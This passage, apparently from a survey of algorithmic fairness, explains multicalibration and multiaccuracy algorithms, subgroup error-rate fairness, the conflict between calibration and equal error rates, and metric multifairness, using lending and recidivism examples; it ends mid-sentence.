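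Suppose a sample has 1,000 applicants, half of whom repay, and 99 evenly split yes/no attributes that have nothing to do with repayment. By chance, each attribute will be slightly more common among either the repayers or the defaulters in the sample. If we select the applicants for whom most of the 99 attributes point towards repayment, about 60% of them will have repaid. This looks conclusive, because chance normally shifts the repayment rate in a group of roughly 500 people by only about 2 percentage points. But among new applicants selected by the same rule, only 50% will repay. An auditor that reuses the sample would accept a score of 0.6 for everyone the rule selects.

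The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for each correction, so that chance patterns in old data cannot affect the new check. However, the bank then needs many times more data.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the amount of data this requires by borrowing a technique from differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Its answers therefore reveal little about the peculiarities of a sample, and sets chosen using those answers behave almost as if they had been chosen before seeing the sample.

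The algorithm accesses the sample only through a separate procedure. It submits a set to the procedure, along with the set's average score as a guess at the set's repayment rate. If the guess is within α/2 of the true rate, the procedure replies only that the guess is close enough. If the guess is off by more than α, the procedure returns an estimate of the rate with random noise added, which the algorithm uses to make a correction. Between those limits, either reply is acceptable.

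The design works because an answer of "close enough" reveals very little about the data. Even if the algorithm checks millions of sets, only the numerical answers reveal much, and each of those leads to a correction. The termination argument already limits the number of corrections.

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, object that the guarantees of multicalibration algorithms cover only the data used for the corrections, not new people. This criticism is fair for programs that repeatedly check one sample without any protection, but it does not apply to the private version, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that its guarantee extends to people outside the sample.

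### A learning algorithm as the auditor

Each pass still has to check every group in C, which is impractical for a class as large as the decision trees in the first section. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore turn the search into a prediction problem.

The algorithm takes the people in one score interval and labels each with the residual f(x) − y. Everyone outside the interval gets the label 0. If the scores in that interval are too high for some group, its members' labels will be positive on average, so membership in the group is positively correlated with the labels. If the scores are too low, the correlation is negative, and reversing the sign of the labels makes it positive. Finding a group with wrong scores therefore means finding a function that predicts the residual, and machine learning has many tools for that. A learning algorithm used this way is called an auditor.

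The theory requires a weak agnostic learner, which is an algorithm with the following guarantee for two thresholds ρ ≥ τ > 0. Write r(x) for the label:

if some c in C has E[c(x)·r(x)] > ρ, the learner returns a function h with E[h(x)·r(x)] > τ.

"Weak" means h may be much less correlated with the labels than the best function in C. "Agnostic" means the learner makes no assumption about where the labels came from. The function h takes values between −1 and 1 and does not have to belong to C. It can assign every person a different value, so it need not describe a group.

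The algorithm then replaces f(x) with f(x) − ηh(x), where η is a small step size. People whose scores h identifies as too high get lower scores, in proportion to h(x). The mean squared distance to p* falls by

2η·E[h(x)(f(x) − p*(x))] − η²·E[h(x)²] ≥ 2ητ − η²,

which equals τ² when η = τ. The earlier argument for termination therefore still works, with τ² in place of m·δ². The algorithm doesn't need to know which group in C was wrong, only a direction that reduces the error.

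For many rich classes, nobody knows of a fast learner with this guarantee. Practical systems use ordinary regression methods instead, and their guarantees depend on how well those methods find the groups the model gets wrong.

### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues built such a system for multiaccuracy in 2018. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, starts from an existing model f₀ and a fairly small set of people with known outcomes. It first splits the population by the model's initial decision, putting everyone with a score of at most 1/2 on one side and everyone else on the other. Each round then has four steps:

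1. Run the auditor three times, on the whole population and on each side of the split. Each time, the auditor fits a function h to the residuals f(x) − y.
2. Measure the correlation E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] for each of the three functions, and keep the function with the largest.
3. If this correlation is at most α, stop and return the current predictor.
4. Otherwise, multiply the score of each person in the corresponding part of the population by e^(−ηh(x)), and rescale so that the probabilities of repaying and defaulting add up to 1.

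Step 4 amounts to multiplying the odds f/(1 − f) by e^(−ηh(x)). If η is 1 and h(x) is 0.2, a score of 0.5 falls to 0.45 and a score of 0.9 falls to 0.88. Scores near 0 or 1 move less and always stay between 0 and 1, so the algorithm doesn't have to reset them.

Kim and colleagues split the population at a score of 1/2 because a model may wrongly approve people for one reason and wrongly refuse them for another. Each reason may be simple enough for the auditor to find separately, even if the combination is too complex. The split can also expose errors that cancel within a group. In the previous section's example of a group with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the two halves fall on opposite sides of the split, where their residuals average −0.2 and +0.2. The split thus adds a crude form of multicalibration with two score levels. It also supports a "do-no-harm" theorem, which limits how much the corrections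 can increase a group's error rate.

The proof that the rounds end uses a different measure of error, the log loss. For each person, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A correction based on a function with correlation above α lowers the average log loss by at least ηα − η²/8, which is 2α² when η is 4α. With α = 0.05, each correction therefore lowers it by at least 0.005. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 starts with a log loss of about 0.69, and log loss is never negative, so the algorithm stops after at most 138 corrections. The limit is lower for a better starting model, falling to 40 if the initial log loss is 0.2.

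Kim and colleagues also propose a faster variant in which the auditor fits the label 1/(1 − f(x) − y) instead of f(x) − y. The new label grows rapidly in magnitude as the model becomes more confidently wrong. For someone who repaid, it is −2 if the score was 0.5 and −10 if the score was 0.1, while the ordinary residuals are −0.5 and −0.9. The worst mistakes therefore have much more influence on the auditor's fit. Under suitable assumptions, halving α adds only a fixed number of rounds, whereas in the basic version it quadruples the limit on rounds.

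Kim and colleagues use two standard methods as auditors. One is ridge regression, which predicts the residual from a weighted sum of a person's features and penalises large weights. The other is a decision tree that asks at most five questions per person. An auditor that can fit very complicated functions will eventually fit noise, so the bank has to balance the auditor's flexibility against the number of rounds. In theory each round uses fresh data. If data are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample and adding noise, as in the private version of the multicalibration algorithm.

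In the four-cell example, whether the algorithm finds the model's errors depends on the auditor. Suppose the original model gives everyone 0.5 and the auditor is a ridge regression on the attributes A and B. The errors cancel within each attribute, so the regression finds nothing and the algorithm stops at once. Adding a feature for "A and B" would solve the problem.

A tree with two questions can describe all four cells, but common methods of growing trees choose one question at a time, according to how much it improves the fit by itself. Neither A nor B improves the fit as a first question, so if there are many other attributes, the tree may use up its questions on irrelevant attributes. When Multiaccuracy Boost stops, the bank therefore learns only that this auditor found no large error. The bank can conclude that no group in C has a large error only if the auditor is guaranteed to search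 C well.

### Correcting the scores or retraining the model

Multiaccuracy Boost changes a model's outputs without changing the model. The bank needs only the scores and some labelled examples, so it can correct a model that it bought from another company and cannot inspect. Kim and colleagues point out that the seller may have little incentive to retrain the model to help a few customers. A simple auditor also needs much less data than a complex model does.

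The drawback is that, if the bank trained the model itself, every labelled example it reserves for corrections is one it could have used for training. Halevy and colleagues argue that this hurts small groups most, because the model has few examples of them to begin with. In their tests of correction methods, they reserve 25% of the training data. If a group makes up 0.25% of a file of 100,000 people, reserving a quarter of its 250 members leaves about 188 for training. With the other 62, the algorithm can estimate the group's repayment rate only to within about 6 percentage points (one standard error), and its estimates become less precise once it divides them by score.

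Halevy and colleagues therefore also study changes to the training itself. One change, called Mixup, creates artificial people by blending pairs of real ones. For example, it might average the features of two borrowers, giving 70% of the weight to one who repaid and 30% to one who defaulted, and assign the result an outcome of 0.7. This leaves all the real data available for training. However, Mixup doesn't search for groups that the model still gets wrong, so a bank that wants a guarantee still has to add a correction step.

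An algorithm can also use the auditor during training. Kearns and colleagues do this for error rates, with an auditor that limits which models the learning algorithm may choose. The correction methods don't restrict the final predictor in this way, because they can keep adding terms to it.

### MCGrad: boosted trees that use their own scores

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that Meta uses to correct hundreds of its models. They wanted to avoid two drawbacks of the 2017 algorithm, which requires users to list the groups to protect and takes longer to run as the list grows. MCGrad's users specify only which features matter, such as age and country, and the algorithm searches for groups that these features can describe.

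It relies on gradient-boosted decision trees, one of the most widely used methods for tabular data. The method builds small trees one after another. Each tree predicts the errors that remain after the previous trees, and the method adds a small fraction of its prediction to the total. MCGrad does this in rounds, with 94 small trees per round by default:

1. Set aside part of the data for validation, and convert the original model's scores to log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)).
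2. Fit a series of boosted trees that correct the current log-odds. The trees can use the person's features and also the person's current score.
3. Multiply the corrected log-odds by whichever constant gives the lowest log loss.
4. Measure the log loss on the validation data. If it has improved, start another round with the new scores.
5. When it stops improving, discard the last round and refit the remaining rounds on all the data.

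Including the current score as a feature connects boosted trees to multicalibration. A tree can split on whether the applicant is under 30, and then on whether the current score is below 0.3. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, then contains the members of one group whose scores fall in one interval. These are the same sets that the 2017 algorithm checks one at a time. Fitting the trees brings the average residual in such sets close to zero.

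One round is usually not enough, because the trees take the old scores as input and their corrections change those scores. After the round, the average residual is close to zero in intervals of the old scores, but multicalibration requires this in intervals of the new scores.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of people with both A and B repay, and 50% of people in each of the other three cells. The original model gives everyone 0.6, which is correct on average. To keep the example simple, let each tree ask only one question. In the first round the current score is the same for everyone, so the trees can use only A and B. Fitted as well as possible, they produce these scores:

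| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repayment rate** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score after round 1** | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| **Score after round 2** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first round gives A, B and the whole population the right average score, but every individual score is wrong by about 0.11. In the second round, the trees can split on whether the current score is above 0.7 or below 0.5, which is enough to correct every score. A third round would change nothing. When the old and new scores match, their intervals match too, so the predictor is multicalibrated for the sets that the trees can describe.

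The rescaling in step 3 saves time. The method adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction, so the total correction tends to be slightly too small. Multiplying all log-odds by a number just above 1 fixes this immediately, whereas trees would need many steps to approximate the same smooth change because they divide people into separate groups.

MCGrad fits every round to the same data, without the fresh samples or privacy noise that the earlier algorithms use. One of its two practical safeguards against fitting chance patterns is the validation test. If even the first round fails to improve the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original model unchanged.

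The other safeguard limits how small a leaf can be. Among people with very low scores, a small sample may contain no repayers by chance, and a tree could then push their scores almost to zero. MCGrad requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the people in a leaf to be at least 20. At a score of 0.5, each person adds 0.25, so 80 people are enough. At a score of 0.01, the leaf needs about 2,020 people, and one would expect about 20 of them to repay.

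Tax and colleagues prove that the log loss on the training data never rises from one round to the next. They also bound the multicalibration error by a quantity that shrinks as successive rounds change the scores less and as each round comes closer to the best possible fit. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the 2017 algorithm because it gives no fixed number of rounds after which the error must be small. It also applies only to the training data, and the validation test does not fully ensure that it holds for new people.

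That test measures the average loss over everyone, so it can end the process while a small group still has the wrong scores. Raising the scores of 1% of the population from 0.5 to a correct 0.6 lowers the average log loss by only about 0.0002. If fitting noise elsewhere in the same round raises the average loss by even slightly more than that, MCGrad discards the whole round, including the small group's correction. The 2017 algorithm would continue until every sufficiently large group in C passed. MCGrad lacks that assurance, but it is faster and checks that its corrections don't make the model worse overall.

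### The correction loop as a game

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many variants of these algorithms, often with separate proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) shows that many of them are versions of one two-player game. A learner chooses a predictor, and an adversary chooses a group, a score interval and a direction ("too high" or "too low"). The adversary wins, and the learner loses, the amount by which the group's scores in that interval are wrong in that direction. A predictor is approximately multicalibrated if no choice by the adversary wins much.

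In the 2017 algorithm, the adversary's best move is to find a set with a large error, and the learner responds by shifting the scores. The shift is a step of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent is a "no-regret" method, meaning that over many rounds its average loss comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Any other no-regret method could replace it. One alternative, Hedge, makes multiplicative changes like those in Multiaccuracy Boost. Haghtalab and colleagues prefer Hedge on theoretical grounds, because gradient descent can be unstable when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Hedge also works better with more than two possible outcomes. With k outcomes, the number of searches the auditor needs grows in proportion to the logarithm of k, whereas an earlier algorithm needed a number proportional to k.

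How the adversary plays affects what the bank receives. If the adversary always makes its best move, at least one of the learner's predictors must be good enough by itself, and the bank can use that one. If both players use no-regret methods, the bank needs less data, but the guarantee covers only a mixture, in which the bank picks one of the predictors at random for each applicant. Two applicants with identical files could then receive different scores, even though the method is intended to make scoring fairer.

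The loop also resembles boosting, which gives Multiaccuracy Boost its name. Boosting combines many rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate predictor. Ordinary boosting learns the outcome from scratch and typically stops without a guarantee about groups. Multiaccuracy Boost starts from a model that already predicts well, uses a deliberately simple auditor, and stops only when that auditor finds no remaining correlation above α.

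The method is older than its use in fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the multiaccuracy version to a 2009 paper by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan on pseudorandomness, the study of objects that look random to any limited test. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, trace a similar connection to cryptography, where a simulator produces fake bits of information about a secret. The fake bits are good enough if no test in a given family can distinguish them from real ones. If the secret is replaced with an applicant, the real bit with the applicant's outcome and the tests with the groups in C, the simulator becomes a multiaccurate predictor. Dwork and colleagues adapted an algorithm for building such simulators into a general template for multicalibration, which also uses no-regret learning.

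## Can error rates be equalised across many groups instead?

Multicalibration applies calibration, one of the three group conditions in the first section, to a rich class of groups. Kearns and colleagues apply the other two conditions, statistical parity and equal error rates, to such a class. They work with classifiers, which give each person a yes/no label instead of a score.

### A group's size times its gap

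Let D(x) be 1 if the classifier labels person x positive and 0 if it does not. Statistical parity over the group class C, with tolerance α, then requires

Pr[c(x) = 1] · |Pr[D(x) = 1] − Pr[D(x) = 1 | c(x) = 1]| ≤ α for every c in C.

The first factor is the group's share of the population. The second is the gap between the rates of positive labels in the group and in the whole population.

The condition on error rates has the same form. A false positive is a person with outcome 0 whom the classifier labels 1, such as a defendant with a high-risk label who would not have reoffended. Write FP(D) for the fraction of all people with outcome 0 who receive the label 1, and FP(D, c) for the same fraction within a group. The requirement is

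Pr[c(x) = 1, y = 0] · |FP(D) − FP(D, c)| ≤ α for every c in C.

The left-hand side measures the group's unfairness. In a file of 2,000 defendants, an unfairness of 0.026 means the group has 52 more or 52 fewer false positives than it would have at the overall rate. A matching formula covers false negatives.

The parity condition is closely related to multiaccuracy. The left-hand side of the parity condition equals |E[c(x)(D(x) − b)]|, where b is the overall rate of positive labels. Multiaccuracy uses the outcome y in place of b, so it compares a group's scores with that group's own outcomes, while parity compares the group's rate of positive labels with the overall rate.

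Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap in false positive rates by the group's size because rates in small groups are unreliable. If a group contains 20 people with outcome 0 and its true false positive rate is 20%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 9 percentage points. As a result, with a tolerance of 0.01, the definition does not protect a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if the classifier labels every member high-risk. Gohar and Cheng object that a definition meant to stop fairness gerrymandering may therefore leave out the minorities who most need it.

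The groups in C can use only protected attributes, such as race and sex, whereas multicalibration allows any feature. If C could use every feature, it would contain the set of people whom the bank approves. Everyone in that set gets a loan, so if the bank approves half of all applicants, the set has a gap of 0.5 and an unfairness of 0.25. Only a classifier that treats all applicants alike would have zero unfairness. Requiring equal approval rates across more groups therefore pushes a classifier towards treating everyone alike, whereas multicalibration across more groups brings a predictor closer to p*.

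### Why checking a classifier is already hard

To check a finished classifier, a regulator has to find the group in C with the largest unfairness. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task the auditor performs in the correction loop for multicalibration.

The two tasks coincide because when a group's approval rate is unusual, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier approves half of all applicants, but 75% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. The group's unfairness is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If we guess that the classifier approves every member and refuses everyone else, we are right 55% of the time, which is 50% plus twice the unfairness. For a group with a low approval rate, we reverse the guess. Finding the group with the greatest unfairness therefore means finding the rule in C that best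 predicts the decisions. The same argument covers false positives if we look only at people with outcome 0.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can find such a rule on every dataset, even when C contains only conjunctions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a corresponding result for learning a multicalibrated predictor, so both approaches have this problem. But the equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so an ordinary learning method that predicts the decisions well on a particular dataset also works as an auditor on that dataset.

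In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) search for the worst-off group in C by solving an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Software for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, but it can prove that no group in C is worse off than the one it returns. They report that this finds unfair groups better than earlier methods. They also use the search in training, adding a constraint each time it finds a group whose unfairness exceeds the tolerance, and often need fewer than ten constraints.

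### The learner and the auditor

To train a classifier that satisfies the requirement, Kearns and colleagues set up a zero-sum game. Each round has two moves:

1. The auditor looks for the group with the largest unfairness. If that exceeds α, it places a penalty of fixed weight on the group. Otherwise it imposes no penalty.
2. The learner retrains its classifier to minimise errors plus penalties.

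The learner can use standard training methods, because a penalty only changes how much each mistake counts. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 10, and the auditor has picked a group that contains a tenth of all non-reoffenders and has too many false positives. A false positive inside the group then counts as 10 mistakes instead of 1. A false positive outside it counts as 0, because it brings the overall rate closer to the group's. The learner must therefore not react to one penalty alone, since it would simply move its mistakes to people outside the group. The game can also reduce unfairness by treating the better-off group worse.

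At the game's equilibrium, the learner makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random from a mixture. This mixture has the lowest error of any that meets the fairness requirement. At least one mixture always meets it, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label has no unfairness.

Kearns and colleagues prove that the game gets close to the equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds if the learner uses a no-regret method that adds random noise to the costs, and if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. For n people, precision ν and failure probability δ, the proof uses 4√n · ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds. With 2,000 people, 95% confidence and a precision of 0.005, that is about a trillion rounds.

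The experiments therefore use a simpler procedure called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's earlier moves. It needs one training run per player in each round and no random noise. It is guaranteed only to converge eventually, with no limit on the number of rounds. Even this guarantee assumes that each player always finds its best move, but in practice both players use linear regression, which can miss it.

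### What equal error rates cost in experiments

Kearns and colleagues first tried fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities. The classifier predicts which communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime. It uses 122 features, and 18 of them, mostly about race, define the groups. C contains every group that a linear threshold rule can pick out. Such a rule selects the communities where a weighted sum of the 18 features exceeds some cut-off. There are infinitely many of these rules.

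Predicting low crime everywhere gives an error of 0.30. At different tolerances, the algorithm produced classifiers ranging from an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 0.21 with no unfairness that the auditor could find. Removing all the detectable unfairness therefore lost half of the improvement over predicting low crime everywhere.

A partial reduction in unfairness raised the error much less. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) cut the unfairness on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this would cut a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

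The second study added three datasets and asked whether such methods are necessary at all. Perhaps equal false positive rates for each single attribute are enough to protect the intersections too. The researchers trained classifiers that met only the single-attribute condition, and then searched them for unfair subgroups:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Did single-attribute fairness nearly suffice? |
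|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | No |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Yes |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | No |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | No |

Fairness gerrymandering can thus arise without anybody intending it. It can also arise with few attributes, since Adult has even fewer than Law School. The Student result is weak evidence, however, because the single-attribute method reached an unfairness of 0.002 at best and the subgroup method reached 0, a difference of less than one false positive among 396 students.

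All these figures come from the training data, so they do not show how fair the classifiers would be to new people. The algorithm converged within thousands of rounds on the Law School dataset, but it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds on Adult.

A weak auditor could make a classifier look fairer than it is. To test this, Kearns and colleagues limited Communities and Crime to two protected attributes and checked 400 groups one by one. At the start, 61% of the groups had an unfairness above 0.02. After 1,300 rounds, none was above 0.0028. So the regression had not missed any large violation in this small problem, though it might with 18 attributes.

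Recent studies disagree about how often checking one attribute at a time misses a problem at the intersections. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) examines a model built on government data. A check by race alone found little bias against people in the category "Africa", but when the researchers combined race with religion, this population had the highest average errors of all the subgroups. In contrast, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026) finds that the error rates of race and gender subgroups in medical models were too uncertain to tell apart.

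*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that training a model to reduce such uncertain gaps lowers its accuracy to correct disparities that are only noise. The paper instead weights groups by evidence rather than size. Its fairness measure counts only the part of a gap that lies beyond the margin of error. If the estimated gap is 0.15 and the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.26, the group counts as 0.04, and if the interval includes zero, the group counts as 0. A training penalty based on the same idea gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than rival methods when groups were small. A small group with a large, well-documented gap therefore gets more weight than under the 2018 definition, but a group with too little data still gets almost none.

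### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Calibration and equal error rates still conflict when each is extended to more groups. The first section showed that calibrated scores cannot also have equal averages across groups among people with the same outcome, unless the groups have equal base rates (the share of members with outcome 1) or prediction is perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the corresponding result for yes/no labels.

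Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk. Let PPV be the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. The tool correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − p)FPR. These two fractions must be in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

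If a high-risk label is equally reliable in two groups but their base rates differ, at least one of the error rates must differ too. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 60% of reoffenders are labelled high-risk. The false positive rate is then 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To raise the rate for white defendants to 42% without making the label less reliable, the tool would have to label 98% of white reoffenders high-risk. The false negative rate would then be 40% for black defendants and 2% for white defendants.

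The conflict remains even when fairness is only approximate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration and balance can both nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that calibration is hard to combine even with the much weaker requirement that groups match on a single weighted sum of their two error rates.

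There is one real exception. Calibration requires each score to mean the same thing in every group, but a high-risk label can cover different scores in different groups. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibrated scores can have equal error rates at a given threshold. Here is a small example, in which a court flags everyone with a score above 0.5:

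| | Score | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1, flagged** | 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| **Group 1, not flagged** | 0.20 | 10 | 40 |
| **Group 2, flagged** | 0.67 | 40 | 20 |
| **Group 2, not flagged** | 0.11 | 10 | 80 |

The scores are calibrated, apart from rounding, and both error rates are 20% in each group, although the base rates are 50% and 33%. But a flag is less reliable in group 2, and whether the error rates are equal depends on the threshold. A court with a threshold of 0.7 would flag half of group 1 and nobody in group 2. Reich and Vijaykumar give an algorithm that searches for the most accurate calibrated scores with equal error rates. They report that on the COMPAS data it can eliminate the error disparities while keeping the scores calibrated.

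### Which condition should give way?

The rain forecasts in the first section showed that unequal error rates can come from uncertainty alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is rare in most populations but more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that predicts genetic risks would have to understate its Ashkenazi customers' risk to equalise its false positive rates. Multicalibration instead makes the company look for further differences within the Ashkenazi population and outside it, so that it cannot rely on ancestry alone.

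They expect this problem to grow with the number of groups. Suppose the strongest students from a minority apply to engineering, while the strongest from the majority apply to business. A predictor of success might have equal error rates for the two populations overall, but forcing the rates to match among engineering applicants and among business applicants as well would be unfair to qualified students from both populations.

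*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends calibration on philosophical grounds, arguing that miscalibrated scores reliably lead to unjustified differences in treatment, whereas unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. But it does not treat calibration as sufficient. A person can still complain that a calibrated procedure exposes them to a greater risk of error than necessary, as the qualified applicants in community S could.

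Supporters of equal error rates can argue that unequal rates harm one group more than another. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to anyone labelled high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the extra sentence is 12 months, the rates of 42% and 26% above mean that black defendants who would not reoffend serve about 1.9 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

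A second argument for equal error rates is based on past injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that when critics call such rates inconsistent with p*, a supporter can answer "yes, and purposely so!" Where discrimination has lowered a community's true repayment probabilities, a bank may have good reason to depart from them.

This is a good reason to depart from p*, but it does not show that we should depart by the amount that equalises error rates. That amount depends on the base rates, whatever their cause, so a genetic difference would require as large a correction as an equal difference due to discrimination. Anyone who wants to correct an injustice must therefore first make a case about what caused the difference. Equalising error rates also does not avoid the problem of biased outcome data, since both error rates depend on the recorded outcomes.

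The right fairness criterion also depends on how the prediction is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means the state holds someone for no good reason. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's score needs those scores to be calibrated.

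### Calibrate first, then adjust the decisions

It is possible to keep calibrated scores and still equalise the error rates of the decisions, by applying different thresholds to different people. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, show how to do this for overlapping groups. Their method puts a price λ_c on the false positives of each group c. A person's total surcharge is

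s(x) = Σ_c λ_c (c(x) − β_c),

where β_c is the group's share of all people with outcome 0. A positive label for x is wrong with probability 1 − f(x), and this mistake now costs 1 + s(x). A negative label is wrong with probability f(x) and costs 1. The positive label is therefore cheaper when

f(x) > (1 + s(x)) / (2 + s(x)), as long as 2 + s(x) is positive.

Without penalties, the threshold is 1/2. If one group has a penalty of 1 and contains a tenth of the people with outcome 0, the threshold rises to 0.66 for its members and falls to 0.47 for everyone else. With 20 overlapping groups, the method needs 20 penalties, whereas setting a separate threshold for every combination of memberships could require more than a million thresholds.

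The algorithm finds the penalties through a game like the one between learner and auditor, but it moves thresholds instead of retraining a model. It needs no new outcome data, because the scores can be used to estimate how many false positives each threshold will produce. A policymaker can later tighten, relax or remove the constraint and still use the same scores.

These advantages depend on very accurate scores. The predictor must be multicalibrated on the protected groups, the sets created by the possible thresholds, and the sets picked out by a chosen class of comparison classifiers. If its tolerance is α, the final error can exceed that of the best fair classifier in the class by up to 4√α + 5α. This bound is 0.45 when α is 0.01, which is too loose to be useful, and about 0.04 when α is 0.0001.

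In practice, the method may work even when the starting model isn't multicalibrated. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested it on census data from Pennsylvania, with groups based on race and gender. They started from ordinary boosted trees, without multicalibrating them, and set a limit of 0.01 on unfairness. The resulting decisions had an unfairness of 0.0098 and an error of 0.199.

Using this method requires knowing each person's groups when the decision is made. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that US law forbids lenders from considering race directly in consumer loan decisions, although they may use it to design and audit their procedures. A US bank therefore could not apply these thresholds to racial groups when making such loans. It could still use the game between learner and auditor, if the learner trains without race and only the auditor uses it.

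## What does accuracy for many groups guarantee to a single person?

The conditions in the previous sections limit average errors over groups, so they don't guarantee that an applicant whom the bank has refused was given the right score. They can still protect most members of a group if the group belongs to the class C and its members are alike.

### Fairness over sets of pairs

In 2018, Kim and colleagues applied the idea of many overlapping groups to individual fairness itself. Metric fairness limits the gap in scores for every pair of people. Their relaxed version, metric multifairness, limits only the average gap over sets of pairs. C is now a class of such sets, for example "one applicant from each of two neighbourhoods, both in steady work". Scores run from −1 to 1 and distances from 0 to 2. The requirement is

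E_S[|f(x) − f(x')|] ≤ E_S[d(x, x')] + τ for every set S in C,

where E_S is the average over the pairs in S and τ is the tolerance. If every set held a single pair, this would be metric fairness with a small tolerance added.

Broad sets give weak protection. Suppose community P has better credit than community Q overall, and the average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is 0.6. The bank can give everyone in P the score 0.3 and everyone in Q the score −0.3. The gap of 0.6 is acceptable for the set of all pairs with one member from each community, yet unqualified members of P score higher than qualified members of Q. If C also contains the set of pairs of qualified members, one from each community, and the distances within these pairs are small, the bank's scores violate the fairness requirement.

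The distance can also express a policy, such as a compromise between calibration and equal error rates, whose conflict the previous section described. Kim and colleagues suggest that a regulator could combine a distance based on credit scores with one that treats the top percentiles of each population as similar, and choose how much weight each gets.

### From an average to most of the pairs

Suppose the pairs in a set S in C have an average distance of at most ε. By the definition, their average gap in scores is then at most ε + τ. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches m/p in at most a fraction p of cases. So for all but at most a fraction p of the pairs in S, the gap in scores is below (ε + τ)/p.

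This turns a condition on averages into a statement about individual pairs. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, it gives:

| Share of the pairs in S | Limit on the gap in scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.5 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the full range. Converted to probabilities, it is the difference between 0.5 and 0.75, which is easily large enough to decide a loan. No proof could improve these figures without further assumptions, because an average gap of 0.05 can come from a gap of 0.5 in a tenth of the pairs and no gap in the rest.

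The result limits how many pairs can have a large gap, but a few people can be in most of those pairs. Imagine 1,000 applicants who are all at distance 0 from one another. The bank gives 990 of them the score 1 and the other ten the score −1. About 2% of the pairs join one of the ten to one of the 990, and each of these has a gap of 2, so the average gap is just under 0.04. The predictor passes with τ = 0.04, although ten people get the worst possible score and 990 equally good applicants get the best. To rule this predictor out, C would need a set that concentrates on pairs involving the ten. Kim and colleagues expect stronger protection when C is rich and a pair belongs to many sets, since each set limits how many of its own pairs can have a large gap.

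### How many judgements does this take?

The bank needs to know only the average distance between applicants over each set in C. To estimate it, a panel of experts can judge a random sample of pairs, and their judgements may be noisy as long as they are right on average. This works even if the true distance is too complicated for anybody to learn. By a standard bound, about 4,600 judged pairs from one set are enough to estimate its average to within 0.04 with 95% confidence. About 22,000 from each set are enough for a million sets at once.

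Finding pairs from small sets is harder. If two groups each contain 5% of applicants, only one random pair in 200 has an applicant from each, so the panel would have to judge about 920,000 random pairs to get 4,600 useful ones. Kim and colleagues reply that a regulator can choose which pairs the panel sees, to suit the groups it wants to protect. That is reasonable for a few known groups, but less so for a million sets when nobody knows in advance which matter.

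To train a predictor, Kim and colleagues start from an arbitrary one and repeat two steps:

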